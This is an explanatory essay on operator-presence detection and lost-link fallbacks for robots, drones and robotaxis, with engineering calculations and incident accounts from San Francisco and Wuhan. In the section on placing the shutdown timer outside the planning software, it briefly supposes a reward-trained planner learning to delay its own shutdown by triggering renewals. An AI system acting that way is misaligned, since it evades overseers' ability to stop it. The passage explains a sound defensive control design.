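An owner who must pull a starter cord after every pause has a good reason to disable the control, so the Commission's original rule let a mower stop the blade by stopping the engine only if the engine had a powered restart. Congress relaxed the rule in 1981, and a mower with a pull cord may now stop its engine if the cord is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or if a shield surrounds the whole machine. Mowers with a brake clutch give owners little reason to disable the control, because letting go stops the blade but leaves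 the engine running.

Gee dealt with a related argument about foot shields. The trade association contended that owners who remove a shield because it catches on the ground have chosen to take the risk. The court disagreed, because Congress had meant the Commission to count injuries from foreseeable misuse. Robot designers should take the same view of their detectors. If operators routinely defeat a detector, its performance in the laboratory is weak evidence of how safe the robot is at work.

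A sensor that recognizes a human hand can help. ABB's *JSHD4*, a hand-held control for people working inside a robot's danger area, has an option that distinguishes a hand from, for example, an elastic band. Trams in Nottingham detect the driver's hand by touch. Ordinary gloves block that sensor, so the cab also has a backup button for cold days.

### Three-position switches

Workers usually program a factory robot with a teach pendant, a portable control box. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* points out that the programmer may be standing within the robot's reach, so a mistaken command can cause an injury. A simple held control, which stops the robot when released, has a serious flaw here because a frightened person may clench it instead of letting go and keep the robot moving.

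The US industrial robot standard reproduced in *Operation of enabling switches* therefore requires a switch with three positions. A light squeeze to the middle position allows the robot to move, and letting go or squeezing harder stops it. Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues explain in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery* that when the operator relaxes after a panicked squeeze, the switch returns through the middle position without turning on, so the robot does not start again.

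An international standard from 2006 limits the force needed to hold the switch in the middle position to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour, because a programmer may have to hold it for a long time. Pushing the switch past the middle must take at least twice as much force as holding it there. Without that difference, programmers concentrating on their work would keep stopping the robot by accident as their grip tightened or loosened.

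Fukui and colleagues work for IDEC, which sells these switches, and they give no figures for how often people clench. The case for the design doesn't depend on that figure, since the switch stops the robot whether the operator clenches or lets go. They also suggest using the switch on lawn mowers and power drills. Current pendants include it. The one in Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Installation*, for example, allows motion only while the operator keeps a controlled grip. If several people are inside the robot's enclosure with their own switches, the international robot standard allows motion only while all of them hold their switches in the middle position.

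A control that the operator has to hold down would stop the path robot within moments of the operator leaving. It would also remove most of the reason for having the robot, because the operator could do nothing else while it worked. This kind of control makes more sense for short, risky jobs, such as driving the robot up a ramp into the van or across a road.

### Periodic checks

An operator who collapses may fall onto a held control and keep it pressed. This happened in the Waterfall train disaster south of Sydney in 2003, when the driver had a fatal heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down.

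Railways check that the driver is still responsive by requiring an action at intervals. In the common form of the German Sifa (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit), the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and shortly afterwards the train brakes. The system requires a release because a slumped driver's weight could keep the pedal pressed.

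A longer interval is less tiresome for the driver but lets the machine travel further before it stops. If a driver collapses onto the pedal just after pressing it, a train at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in the 30 seconds before the warning light comes on. The path robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, would cover 45 metres in that time. Some versions of Sifa also measure distance, which limits how far a fast train can run between checks.

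Drivers can also pass the check without being alert. East Germany had serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep while the pedal was still being operated. Its railway responded with a version that turns on a light at random times and distances, which the driver must acknowledge by pressing a button. The random timing makes the response less likely to become a habit.

Periodic checks suit the path robot better than a held control, because the operator can do other work between checks. The robot could send a request to the operator's phone every ten minutes and stop if nobody answered. But tapping "yes" soon becomes as automatic as working the pedal. A safer request would ask something the operator can answer only by looking at the robot or its video, such as which side of the path it is on.

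### Cords, seats and tags

A kill cord on a motorboat runs from a switch near the controls to the driver's life jacket or wrist. If the driver goes overboard, the cord pulls out of the switch and the engine stops. Otherwise, an outboard motor that nobody is steering can swing hard to one side and send the boat in tight circles around the people in the water, with the propeller still turning.

A boat's kill cord detects only whether the driver has moved too far from the controls. If the driver faints in the seat, the cord stays attached and the engine keeps running. A cord worn on the wrist can slip off without stopping the engine. Drivers who move around the boat find the cord a nuisance, and some attach it to the boat instead of themselves. People have been killed or lost limbs as a result.

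Seat switches work in a similar way. A riding mower can cut its engine when no weight is on the seat, even if it is parked with its blades stopped. A heavy bag on the seat would keep the engine running after the driver leaves, and a bump that lifts the driver might stop it. On a tractor, the switch cuts the engine only when the engine is driving the wheels or an attached tool, so the farmer can otherwise climb down without having to restart it afterward.

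A radio tag can replace the cord when the operator needs to walk about. The robot stops if it can no longer detect the tag within a set distance. Some keyless cars already use this idea by shutting off the engine sooner if the fob is outside. The tag's main weakness is that it can be separated from the operator. If the path robot's operator hangs a jacket on the robot with the tag in the pocket and then leaves, the robot will keep detecting the tag all night and won't register that the operator has gone.

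### Radio ranging and cameras

Some tags also let the robot measure how far away they are. The simplest method uses signal strength, which falls with distance. But the operator's own body, a wet hedge or a parked van also weakens the signal, so an operator who turns round may seem to have walked away. A more accurate method times a signal's trip to the tag and back. An error of a billionth of a second in the round-trip time shifts the estimate by about 15 centimetres, because radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in that time. If a wall blocks the direct route and the signal arrives by reflection, the tag appears further away than it is.

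A camera needs no tag, but it has to find a person and confirm that the person is the operator. On a public path, a detector that accepts any human figure would mistake a jogger for the operator. A bright jacket with a printed code would help the camera recognise the operator, but the camera would also accept anyone else wearing it. Darkness, rain on the lens or a passing lorry can hide an operator who hasn't moved.

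Distance is also a poor guide to whether anyone is in charge. An operator 80 metres away on open ground with a clear view and a working stop button may have better control than one 10 metres away behind a shed. A designer who uses ranging should base the limit on how far away the operator can be and still see and stop the robot. This distance varies along the route.

### Heartbeats

A remote operator has no lever or cord, so the robot relies on messages. A heartbeat is a short message that the operator's device sends at fixed intervals, perhaps ten times a second, to show that it is still connected. Each one resets a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a limit called the time-out, the robot treats its operator as gone. Many spacecraft use a similar timer, which any valid command resets.

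The tablet sends heartbeats automatically, so they show that it is connected, not that anyone is holding it. If the operator leaves the tablet on the van's passenger seat and goes to lunch, the robot cannot detect that they have gone. The program that sends heartbeats may also keep running after the screen has frozen, so the link appears healthy but the operator cannot stop the robot. And if the network stores messages during an interruption and delivers them late, old heartbeats can reset the timer after the tablet has stopped sending. Numbering and time-stamping the messages prevents this, provided the robot rejects old ones.

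Designers can make heartbeats more informative by having the tablet send them only while the operator keeps a thumb on the screen. The tablet then works as a held control. It gives the same protection if the operator leaves, but operators may also be tempted to defeat it by taping something over the button.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The robot keeps moving while the timer runs, and then needs room to brake. The total distance is

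d = v(T + r) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, T is the time-out, r is the delay between the time-out and the start of braking, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot. The first part is the distance covered at full speed, and the second is the braking distance.

The path robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second with a time-out of 2 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds, covers 3.15 metres before it brakes. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared adds 0.75 metres, so the robot stops 3.9 metres from where it received the last heartbeat. That distance is acceptable in the middle of an empty park but too far when a road is 3 metres away.

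The robot covers most of the distance while waiting for the time-out, so better brakes would save less than a metre, while halving the time-out would save 1.5 metres. Speed makes a larger difference because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 3 metres per second, the total distance rises to 9.3 metres. If wet leaves cut the braking force to a third, the robot needs 5.4 metres at its normal speed.

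### False stops

A short time-out keeps the distance small but makes the robot stop whenever the radio loses a few messages in a row. Suppose the tablet sends ten heartbeats a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the link loses 5% of them independently. The chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the robot stops after three losses in a row, the expected number of false stops is 36,000 × 0.95 × 0.05³, or about four an hour, where the 0.95 ensures that only runs beginning after a received heartbeat are counted. If the robot waits for five losses, the same calculation gives about one false stop in 90 hours.

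On these figures, waiting longer is worthwhile. Waiting for two more missed heartbeats adds 0.2 seconds and 30 centimetres of travel, but makes false stops 400 times rarer.

On real radio links, whatever blocks one heartbeat usually blocks the next. A building can block the signal for the several seconds a robot spends behind it. A nearby device on the same frequency may transmit for a while, and a robot that switches between phone masts can lose all messages until the new connection is ready. Reflected signals can cancel each other out at particular spots, and a robot that stops in one may stay cut off until something moves.

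Suppose the link in the example still loses 5% of heartbeats overall, but after one loss the next heartbeat has an 80% chance of being lost too (the 80% is illustrative, not measured). The losses then come in about 360 bursts an hour, averaging five heartbeats, or half a second, each.

| Robot stops after | Time-out | Distance travelled | False stops if losses are independent | False stops if losses come in bursts |
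|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 losses in a row | 0.3 s | 1.35 m | About 4 an hour | About 230 an hour |
| 5 losses in a row | 0.5 s | 1.65 m | About 1 in 90 hours | About 150 an hour |
| 20 losses in a row | 2 s | 3.9 m | Practically never | About 5 an hour |

When losses come in bursts, raising the limit from three losses to five removes only about a third of the false stops. Even the 2-second time-out leaves five false stops an hour, although the calculation that treats losses as independent predicts a wait far longer than the age of the universe for just one. An average loss rate is therefore nearly useless for choosing a time-out. The designer needs to drive the actual route, record how long each interruption lasts, and count how many exceed the proposed limit. A second radio on another network helps only if the two don't fail together, and both may well fail behind a hill.

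A robot that loses contact with its operator behind a hill would be wrong to conclude that the operator had left, but right to conclude that nobody could control it. Whether the detection is false therefore depends on which of the two it is meant to indicate. Most of the nuisance comes from interruptions too short to matter. How the robot should respond to a long one is a separate design decision.

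### Presence and supervision

All these methods detect whether the operator, or the operator's equipment, is present, but a person can be present without supervising. An operator absorbed in a phone call on a bench two metres from the path robot may not notice a child reaching for the brush, while an employee watching live video in another city might notice and press stop. A detector based on distance would still register the operator as present and the employee as absent.

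A working heartbeat shows that a stop command could probably get through, and an answered check shows that somebody was awake and responding at that moment. A robot with a remote operator needs at least both. Even together, they don't show that the operator is watching the robot, because an employee can answer a prompt about one robot while another is heading for a kerb.

The gap widens as one employee supervises more robots. Someone who divides their attention equally among 20 video feeds can watch each for three seconds a minute. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 85 metres between looks. A desk camera could confirm that the employee is facing the screens, and an eye tracker could identify which feed they are looking at, but neither can establish that they have understood the picture. Test questions at random times give better evidence of understanding, but each one takes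 attention away from the robots.

Engineers treat monitoring the operator as part of a robot's job. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into six broad categories. One category covers monitoring how both the people and the robots are performing, for example with a system that detects a tired operator and adjusts the work. They tested the categories on another 448 requirements and could classify 412.

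The study analysed documents and did not test any detector, so it is evidence about what designers and regulators ask for. It gives no error rate for detecting fatigue, inattention or absence. Mavridou and colleagues also left out sources on autonomous systems that work without human collaboration. That was reasonable for a study of teamwork, but a robot is working without human collaboration once its operator has walked away.

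## What a machine should do once its operator is gone

When a machine's time-out expires, it has to follow a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. The obvious rule is to stop, but a machine can stop in several ways, and it may lose its operator in a place where stopping is dangerous. The designer has to consider what keeps the machine stable and what is likely to be around it.

Most designs use one of six responses or combine several. A drone might hover for a minute, then fly home, land and turn off its motors.

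| Response | Machines and places it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | Slow wheeled machines on level ground; blades and brushes | The machine rolls, falls or drops its load |
| Brake, then cut power | Wheeled robots on paths and pavements | It blocks the place where it stopped |
| Stop and hold position under power | Legged robots; hovering drones; most robots during a short radio gap | The battery runs down, or a fault sets the machine moving again |
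| Move aside, then stop | Robotaxis; robots on crossings or railway tracks | Nobody supervises the move |
| Return to base | Aircraft and boats with open space around them | The base has moved, or something blocks the way back |
| Finish the task | Short tasks that are more dangerous half done, such as crossing a road | The task has no clear end |

Moving aside, returning to base and finishing the task all keep a machine moving with nobody in charge, so they make sense only if its sensors, steering and brakes still work. A robot whose navigation has failed should stop where it is, even in a poor spot, because it may hit something on the way to a better one.

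### The three stop categories

Factory engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. The usual scheme comes from IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes its three categories:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

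The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design, a trade magazine. A robot in a category 2 stop is stopped but not off. Category 0 and 1 stops turn the robot off only if the power can't come back until a person deliberately restores it.

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says that a risk assessment of the machine must determine the stop category. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops but not category 2. This is sensible for a factory arm, because a software fault can't drive a motor that has no power.

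### How cutting the power can hurt someone

Category 0 can work even if the machine's computer has crashed, which is a large advantage when no operator is there to help, but the machine can then no longer control how it comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down.

If the path robot loses power at 1.5 metres per second and has no brake that works without electricity, it will coast. With friction slowing it by 0.3 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure for small wheels on a firm path, it would stop after 3.75 metres, compared with 0.75 metres under braking. On a downhill slope steeper than about 3%, it would speed up instead.

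A spring-loaded brake solves this problem for wheeled robots. Electricity holds the brake open, so it closes when the power is cut. With this brake, a slow robot can safely use a category 0 stop on most paths. A faster one should use category 1, so that it slows down under control and doesn't skid or tip over.

Brakes do not help a machine that needs power to stay up or hold a load. Without power, a drone falls, an electromagnet drops what it is carrying, and a two-legged robot topples.

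### A humanoid that stops by standing

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a walking robot. They work for Siemens, which makes much of the safety equipment they used. Machine safety standards normally assume that a machine is safe without power. A walking robot has no such state, a problem they call the "fail-passive gap". They chose balanced standing as the safe state, in which the robot stops walking but its motors and balancing program keep it upright.

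Their robot, a Unitree G1 EDU, carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. A safety computer outside the robot sent it messages over a wireless link. The robot had to stop and stand if someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, or if the messages stopped arriving. After any stop, it could not move again until the operator had dealt with the cause and confirmed this on a screen.

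Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways: they turned off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety computer. They tried each method three times. In all 12 trials the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

That is encouraging, but 12 trials can't show that falls are rare. A robot that falls in one stop out of five would still get through 12 independent trials without falling about 7% of the time. The robot could fall because stopping too abruptly can upset its balance. If the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

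Most of the delay was mechanical. The robot needed 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest, while detection, computing and radio together normally took about a tenth of a second. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to assume an ordinary radio delay. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the time-out allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

The difference affects where the light curtain has to go. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger as

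S = KT + C

where K is a person's assumed speed, T is the total time the machine takes to stop, and C allows for how far a person can reach through the curtain before it detects them. With K at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking, KT is about 1.8 metres at 1.1 seconds and 2 metres at 1.3. Both are longer than the short side of the work cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

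Ding and colleagues do not claim that their robot meets a safety standard. They compare its stop with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power. The whole Siemens system has a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no such figure, because its stop depends on the manufacturer's balancing program and on an onboard computer that has no safety rating. They left stopping distance, false stops and lost messages to a later study. They worked indoors with a single access point, so their results are weak evidence about a robot that moves between phone masts.

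They tentatively liken the stop to category 1. But a category 1 stop ends with the power off, and this robot needs power to stay standing, so category 2 looks like a closer match. If so, the safest available stop for a humanoid is in the category that, according to wenglor's glossary, must not be used in an emergency.

Standing also works only temporarily if the operator never comes back, because the robot will fall when its battery runs out. It should sit or lie down while it still has enough charge, then cut its own power. Ding and colleagues did not test this.

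### The thrashing robot in Beijing

According to press accounts, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing lost its controller link in August 2026 and did not stop safely. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that it fell onto its back after the link "reportedly failed" and thrashed its arms and legs. Engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to struggle to switch it off. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, describes a robot on the ground whose legs kept moving after its remote control stopped working.

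These accounts rely on online video, so their agreement does not independently confirm what happened. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) cites a technical malfunction as the cause but does not name the robot's maker. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) also mentions erratic thrashing, but in an AI-generated summary. The lost link may have caused the fall, or a single fault may have caused both.

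If the accounts are roughly right, a robot's safe state can change in a moment. Once a humanoid is on its back, cutting the power is the best way to protect the people around it, because it can hardly fall any further. A balancing program that doesn't detect the fall might keep driving the legs, though nobody has established that this happened in Beijing. A humanoid therefore needs a sensor that detects a fall and cuts the power, and a switch that people can use without coming within reach of its limbs.

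### Drones that lose their link

A drone out of radio contact can't wait for long, because it uses battery charge or fuel just to stay in the air. Manufacturers give it a lost-link routine, a sequence of actions it follows without commands. A small drone with rotors may hover in case the signal returns, then climb to a preset height, fly back to its take-off point and land.

The operator has to get the settings right before take-off. If the return height is lower than a tree on the way home, the drone may hit it. If the operator launched the drone from a moving boat, the recorded take-off point may be open water by the time the drone gets back.

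On 31 January 2017, a US Army drone flew to another state after losing contact with its operators. Soldiers launched the Shadow RQ-7 on a training mission from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona at 17:16 and lost contact almost immediately, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). The article lists an automatic return to the launch site among the software's intended functions. Fortune (2017) describes the typical routine as hovering until contact is restored, though a fixed-wing aircraft like the Shadow has to circle instead.

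The drone did neither for long, if at all. Army Times reported that the Army searched, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby. On 9 February a hiker found it 623 miles away, in the mountains west of Evergreen, Colorado. It was stuck in a tree and missing a wing.

Fortune gives the Shadow drone's normal range as 77 miles, and CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* gives about 134, both shorter than the flight. These figures probably describe how far away soldiers can control the drone, not how far it can fly on its fuel. CBS News also reports that it can fly for eight or nine hours, long enough to cover 623 miles at 70 to 78 miles an hour. Anyone looking for a lost machine should use the distance it can fly on its fuel.

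The Army was still investigating when these reports appeared, and they do not explain why the routine failed. The defence analyst Paul Scharre remarked in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not keep going into Colorado. A drone needs a separate limit to stop it from doing so, such as an independent device that ends the flight if the aircraft leaves the training area. This would probably wreck the drone, but a crash on an empty range is better than letting a 450-pound aircraft fly over towns for hours.

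### Where a robotaxi may stop

An automated car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The term appears in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 car has to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over.

A car stopped in a traffic lane is stable in a sense, but other drivers have to avoid it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as stable. He says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 automation.

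### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. The company's product director told city supervisors that the cars had coped early on. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the remote checks were overloading the system by evening.

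A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and a blackout raises requests from 500 an hour to 900. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour. These figures are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

The fullest public record is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator by the agency that runs the city's streets and buses. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car later drove on in 96% of these cases, and people had to retrieve it in the other 64 or so.

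Some of the stopped cars were in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move one before more crews could get in. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold.

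At a regulator's conference, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three such cases. The city identified 42 incidents of all kinds involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it believes busy staff left many unrecorded. It also says it can't easily separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

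Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m. and told the cars to pull over, so that it could return them to their depots in waves. The company says this kept them from adding to the congestion. However, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., which suggests that the order came late, although some of these reports may concern cars that had been stuck for a while. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. He blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software.

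Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also affected mobile networks. Some cars may therefore have lost their link altogether. According to Waymo, though, the main problem was a shortage of people to answer the cars. A heartbeat would not have detected this shortage, because it shows only that the link works. A car waiting for an answer therefore needs its own time-out, after which it acts as though it had no operator and gets out of the traffic.

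Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages, so they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and revising its rules on when the cars ask for confirmation. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had also trained its hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queues, but humans will also check fewer of the cars' decisions at dangerous junctions.

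### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. Police said reports began arriving at around 9 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Their preliminary finding was a "system malfunction", which they did not explain. They said the passengers got out safely and nobody was injured.

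The number of cars is less certain. The Los Angeles Times attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, but a Reuters report in The Standard attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video from a Shanghai news outlet.

One passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger opened the door and left. Others were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out. Local media reported that some waited nearly two hours.

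The press has said more than the police about the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 100 days later, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. The article puts the number at 80 to 100 cars and mentions several rear-end collisions, but gives no source for its explanation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the company has never published the cause, but that customer service told one passenger there was a network fault, which is consistent with this explanation.

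If the press explanation is right, the cars created a hazard by following their safety rule. A draft Chinese standard would require automated cars to handle lost communication themselves. A car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road does so only in the narrowest sense, because it becomes a hazard to other traffic.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In August the cars reappeared in some suburban districts, where the roads are simpler. FintecDaily found no published account of a technical fix. It did find that the service's terms, updated on 18 August, list network failure and lost communication among the risks passengers accept when they order a car. That clause may help Baidu in a dispute, but it doesn't change where a car stops when it loses its connection.

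### What the path robot should do

The path robot is slower than a car and can usually stop within a metre, so it can afford to be more cautious. Its operator should mark refuges on its map before the job starts. A refuge is a level spot at the edge of the path, away from doors, ramps and cycle lanes. When the robot loses contact with its operator, it could then follow these steps:

1. Cut power to the brush and brake. If the robot is on a road or railway crossing, it first drives clear of the crossing at low speed.
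2. Hold position for 30 seconds with the drive power on. If the link returns in that time and the way is clear, carry on.
3. If the link does not return, drive back along the route just covered, at 0.5 metres per second, for up to 30 metres. Stop at the first refuge. If the sensors, steering or brakes are faulty, skip this step.
4. Lower the brush, set the parking brake and cut the drive power, which is a category 1 stop.
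5. Keep a warning light on, and send the robot's position to the operator and to a second named person as soon as a signal is available. Do not move again until a person deliberately restarts the robot.

The times and distances are examples, and the operator should adjust them to the site. Driving back makes sense because the robot has just covered that ground and its radio was working there. The trip takes a minute at most, and the operator can take over if the signal returns on the way.

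Ding and colleagues' humanoid needed a manual reset after every stop, which is reasonable in a small cell with the operator close by. On a path where the radio drops out several times an hour, an operator who had to reset the robot each time would be tempted to bypass the system, so the robot resumes by itself after a short dropout. There is a small risk that someone will step up to the robot just as it sets off, so it should sound a warning and start slowly.

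If the radio works but the operator doesn't answer, the robot should still go to a refuge and cut its drive power, though it doesn't need to look for a signal. Returning to base would be riskier, because the van may have gone and the route may cross a road. Finishing the task isn't a safe fallback either, because the instruction "keep going" has no end point.

### When a whole fleet stops

These steps work for one robot in trouble. In a fleet, many robots may need help at once because they share a network, a map and software.

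Suppose one worker can fetch a stranded robot in 20 minutes. If 50 robots each break down once a month at random times, the worker has fewer than two to fetch on an average day. If a network failure strands all 50 at once, fetching them all takes almost 17 hours. An owner who hires only enough staff for an average day will have far too few during such a failure.

Koopman worried about what would have happened in San Francisco in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. The problem has also arisen without a citywide blackout. According to SFMTA, on 8 June 2025 dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

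The best time to clear a fleet off the road is while the machines can still move. Once the queue for remote help passes a set length, an owner could stop sending out new jobs and order the machines to park. The machines also need enough safe places to stop, because 50 robots heading for the same one will block the path. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

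SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies test those plans with local agencies, on the road where necessary. A company with a few dozen pavement robots could run a small version of the test on a quiet morning by cutting the robots' network connection, noting where they stop and timing how long staff take to collect them.

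## Designing machines to be off unless someone keeps them on

A fallback routine starts only when a machine detects a problem, so it won't start if the operator has left but a tablet in the empty van keeps sending heartbeats. A default-off design avoids this problem by requiring a person to act to keep the robot running. The operator grants permission to run for a limited time, and the robot shuts down unless a person renews it. The designer doesn't have to work out why nobody renewed it, because the robot shuts down whatever the reason.

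### How time-limited permission works

On the path robot, the design could work like this:

1. The robot begins with no power to its motors.
2. A person standing next to it checks the surroundings and grants permission to run for 15 minutes inside an area marked on the map.
3. Two minutes before the permission expires, the robot sends a request to the operator's phone.
4. If the operator looks at the robot or its video and renews the permission, it lasts for 15 minutes from that moment.
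5. If nobody renews it, the robot drops its task, parks at a refuge and cuts its drive power. If it crosses the boundary, it brakes at once, because its navigation may be at fault.
6. The robot stays off until a person comes to it and resets it by hand.

In symbols, the robot may move at time t only while

t < t₀ + T and x(t) is inside A

where t₀ is the time of the last renewal, T is the length of the permission, x(t) is the robot's position and A is the permitted area. Once either condition fails, the robot locks itself off, and a later renewal from the phone has no effect.

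A renewal must not add 15 minutes to the time left, or an operator could tap ten times and leave the robot free to run for two and a half hours. Rebooting must not restart the 15 minutes either, or a faulty robot that rebooted every ten minutes would never run out of time.

The boundary matters as much as the time limit, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel 1,350 metres in 15 minutes. The operator has to draw the boundary far enough from any road to leave room for braking. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres under trees, so the boundary needs a wider margin there. A robot that loses its position for more than a few seconds should stop, as it would if it had crossed the boundary.

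A manual reset is necessary because whatever caused the shutdown may still be there. On the Warthog, a large outdoor robot from Clearpath Robotics, the stop buttons lock when somebody presses them. A person has to twist free the buttons on the robot and the one on the wireless remote before the robot can leave stop mode. *Operator Interface*, a chapter of the manual for an Omron cart-carrying robot, describes a second step. After twisting the button free, the user must enable the motors with an on-screen prompt, an ON button or a software command. The software command would be a weak point in a default-off design, because if an expired timer had stopped the robot and nobody had pressed the button, another program could undo the shutdown with no person nearby.

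### Why the timer belongs outside the planning software

The program that plans the robot's route is a bad place to keep the timer. If that program freezes, the timer freezes too, perhaps while the last command is still driving the wheels. A programmer who updates the route planner might also break the timer without noticing. And if engineers train the planner with rewards for cleared path alone, the training could favour behaviour that delays the shutdown, such as triggering a renewal.

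Running the timer on a separate small controller with its own clock is safer. The controller sends current to a relay, an electrically operated switch, which connects the motors to the battery only while that current flows. If the controller fails, a wire breaks or the permission runs out, a spring opens the relay and the motors lose power. The operator's device sends renewals straight to the controller. The planning software can request an early stop but cannot extend its own permission. Relay contacts occasionally weld shut, so careful designers put two relays in series and test each one at start-up.

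Only the planner can steer the robot to a refuge, so the controller should signal the planner before shutdown, allow a fixed time for parking, and then cut the power whether or not the robot has parked. The stop button on Omron's robot similarly cuts motor power after one second, so that the software can bring the robot to a halt first.

Robot builders can buy such a controller ready-made. A data sheet from Clearpath Robotics describes one with relay outputs that stop the drive equipment directly and a duplicated stop circuit with no single point of failure, though that is the vendor's claim. The controller alone doesn't make a robot safe, and FORT Robotics' *Fort VSC-006 User manual* (2021) cautions that designers must connect it so that the robot cannot move once the enabling signal drops. If the builder wires that signal to the planning computer instead of the motors, a safe shutdown again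 depends on that computer.

### The AutoRally car

AutoRally, a research car built at Georgia Tech, is a well-documented example of a stop that lies partly outside the software. The car is a fifth of normal size, but it weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h, so it could badly injure a bystander. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe a safety system with three layers:

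- A relay in the throttle wire, which the operator controls from a hand-held radio transmitter. It opens if the transmitter's signal fails or the car loses power.
- A switch that lets the operator take over the driving from the same transmitter.
- A software message called a runstop, which tells the car whether it may drive itself. One source is a box with a button, which sends the message five times a second to every AutoRally car in range, so that one press can stop them all.

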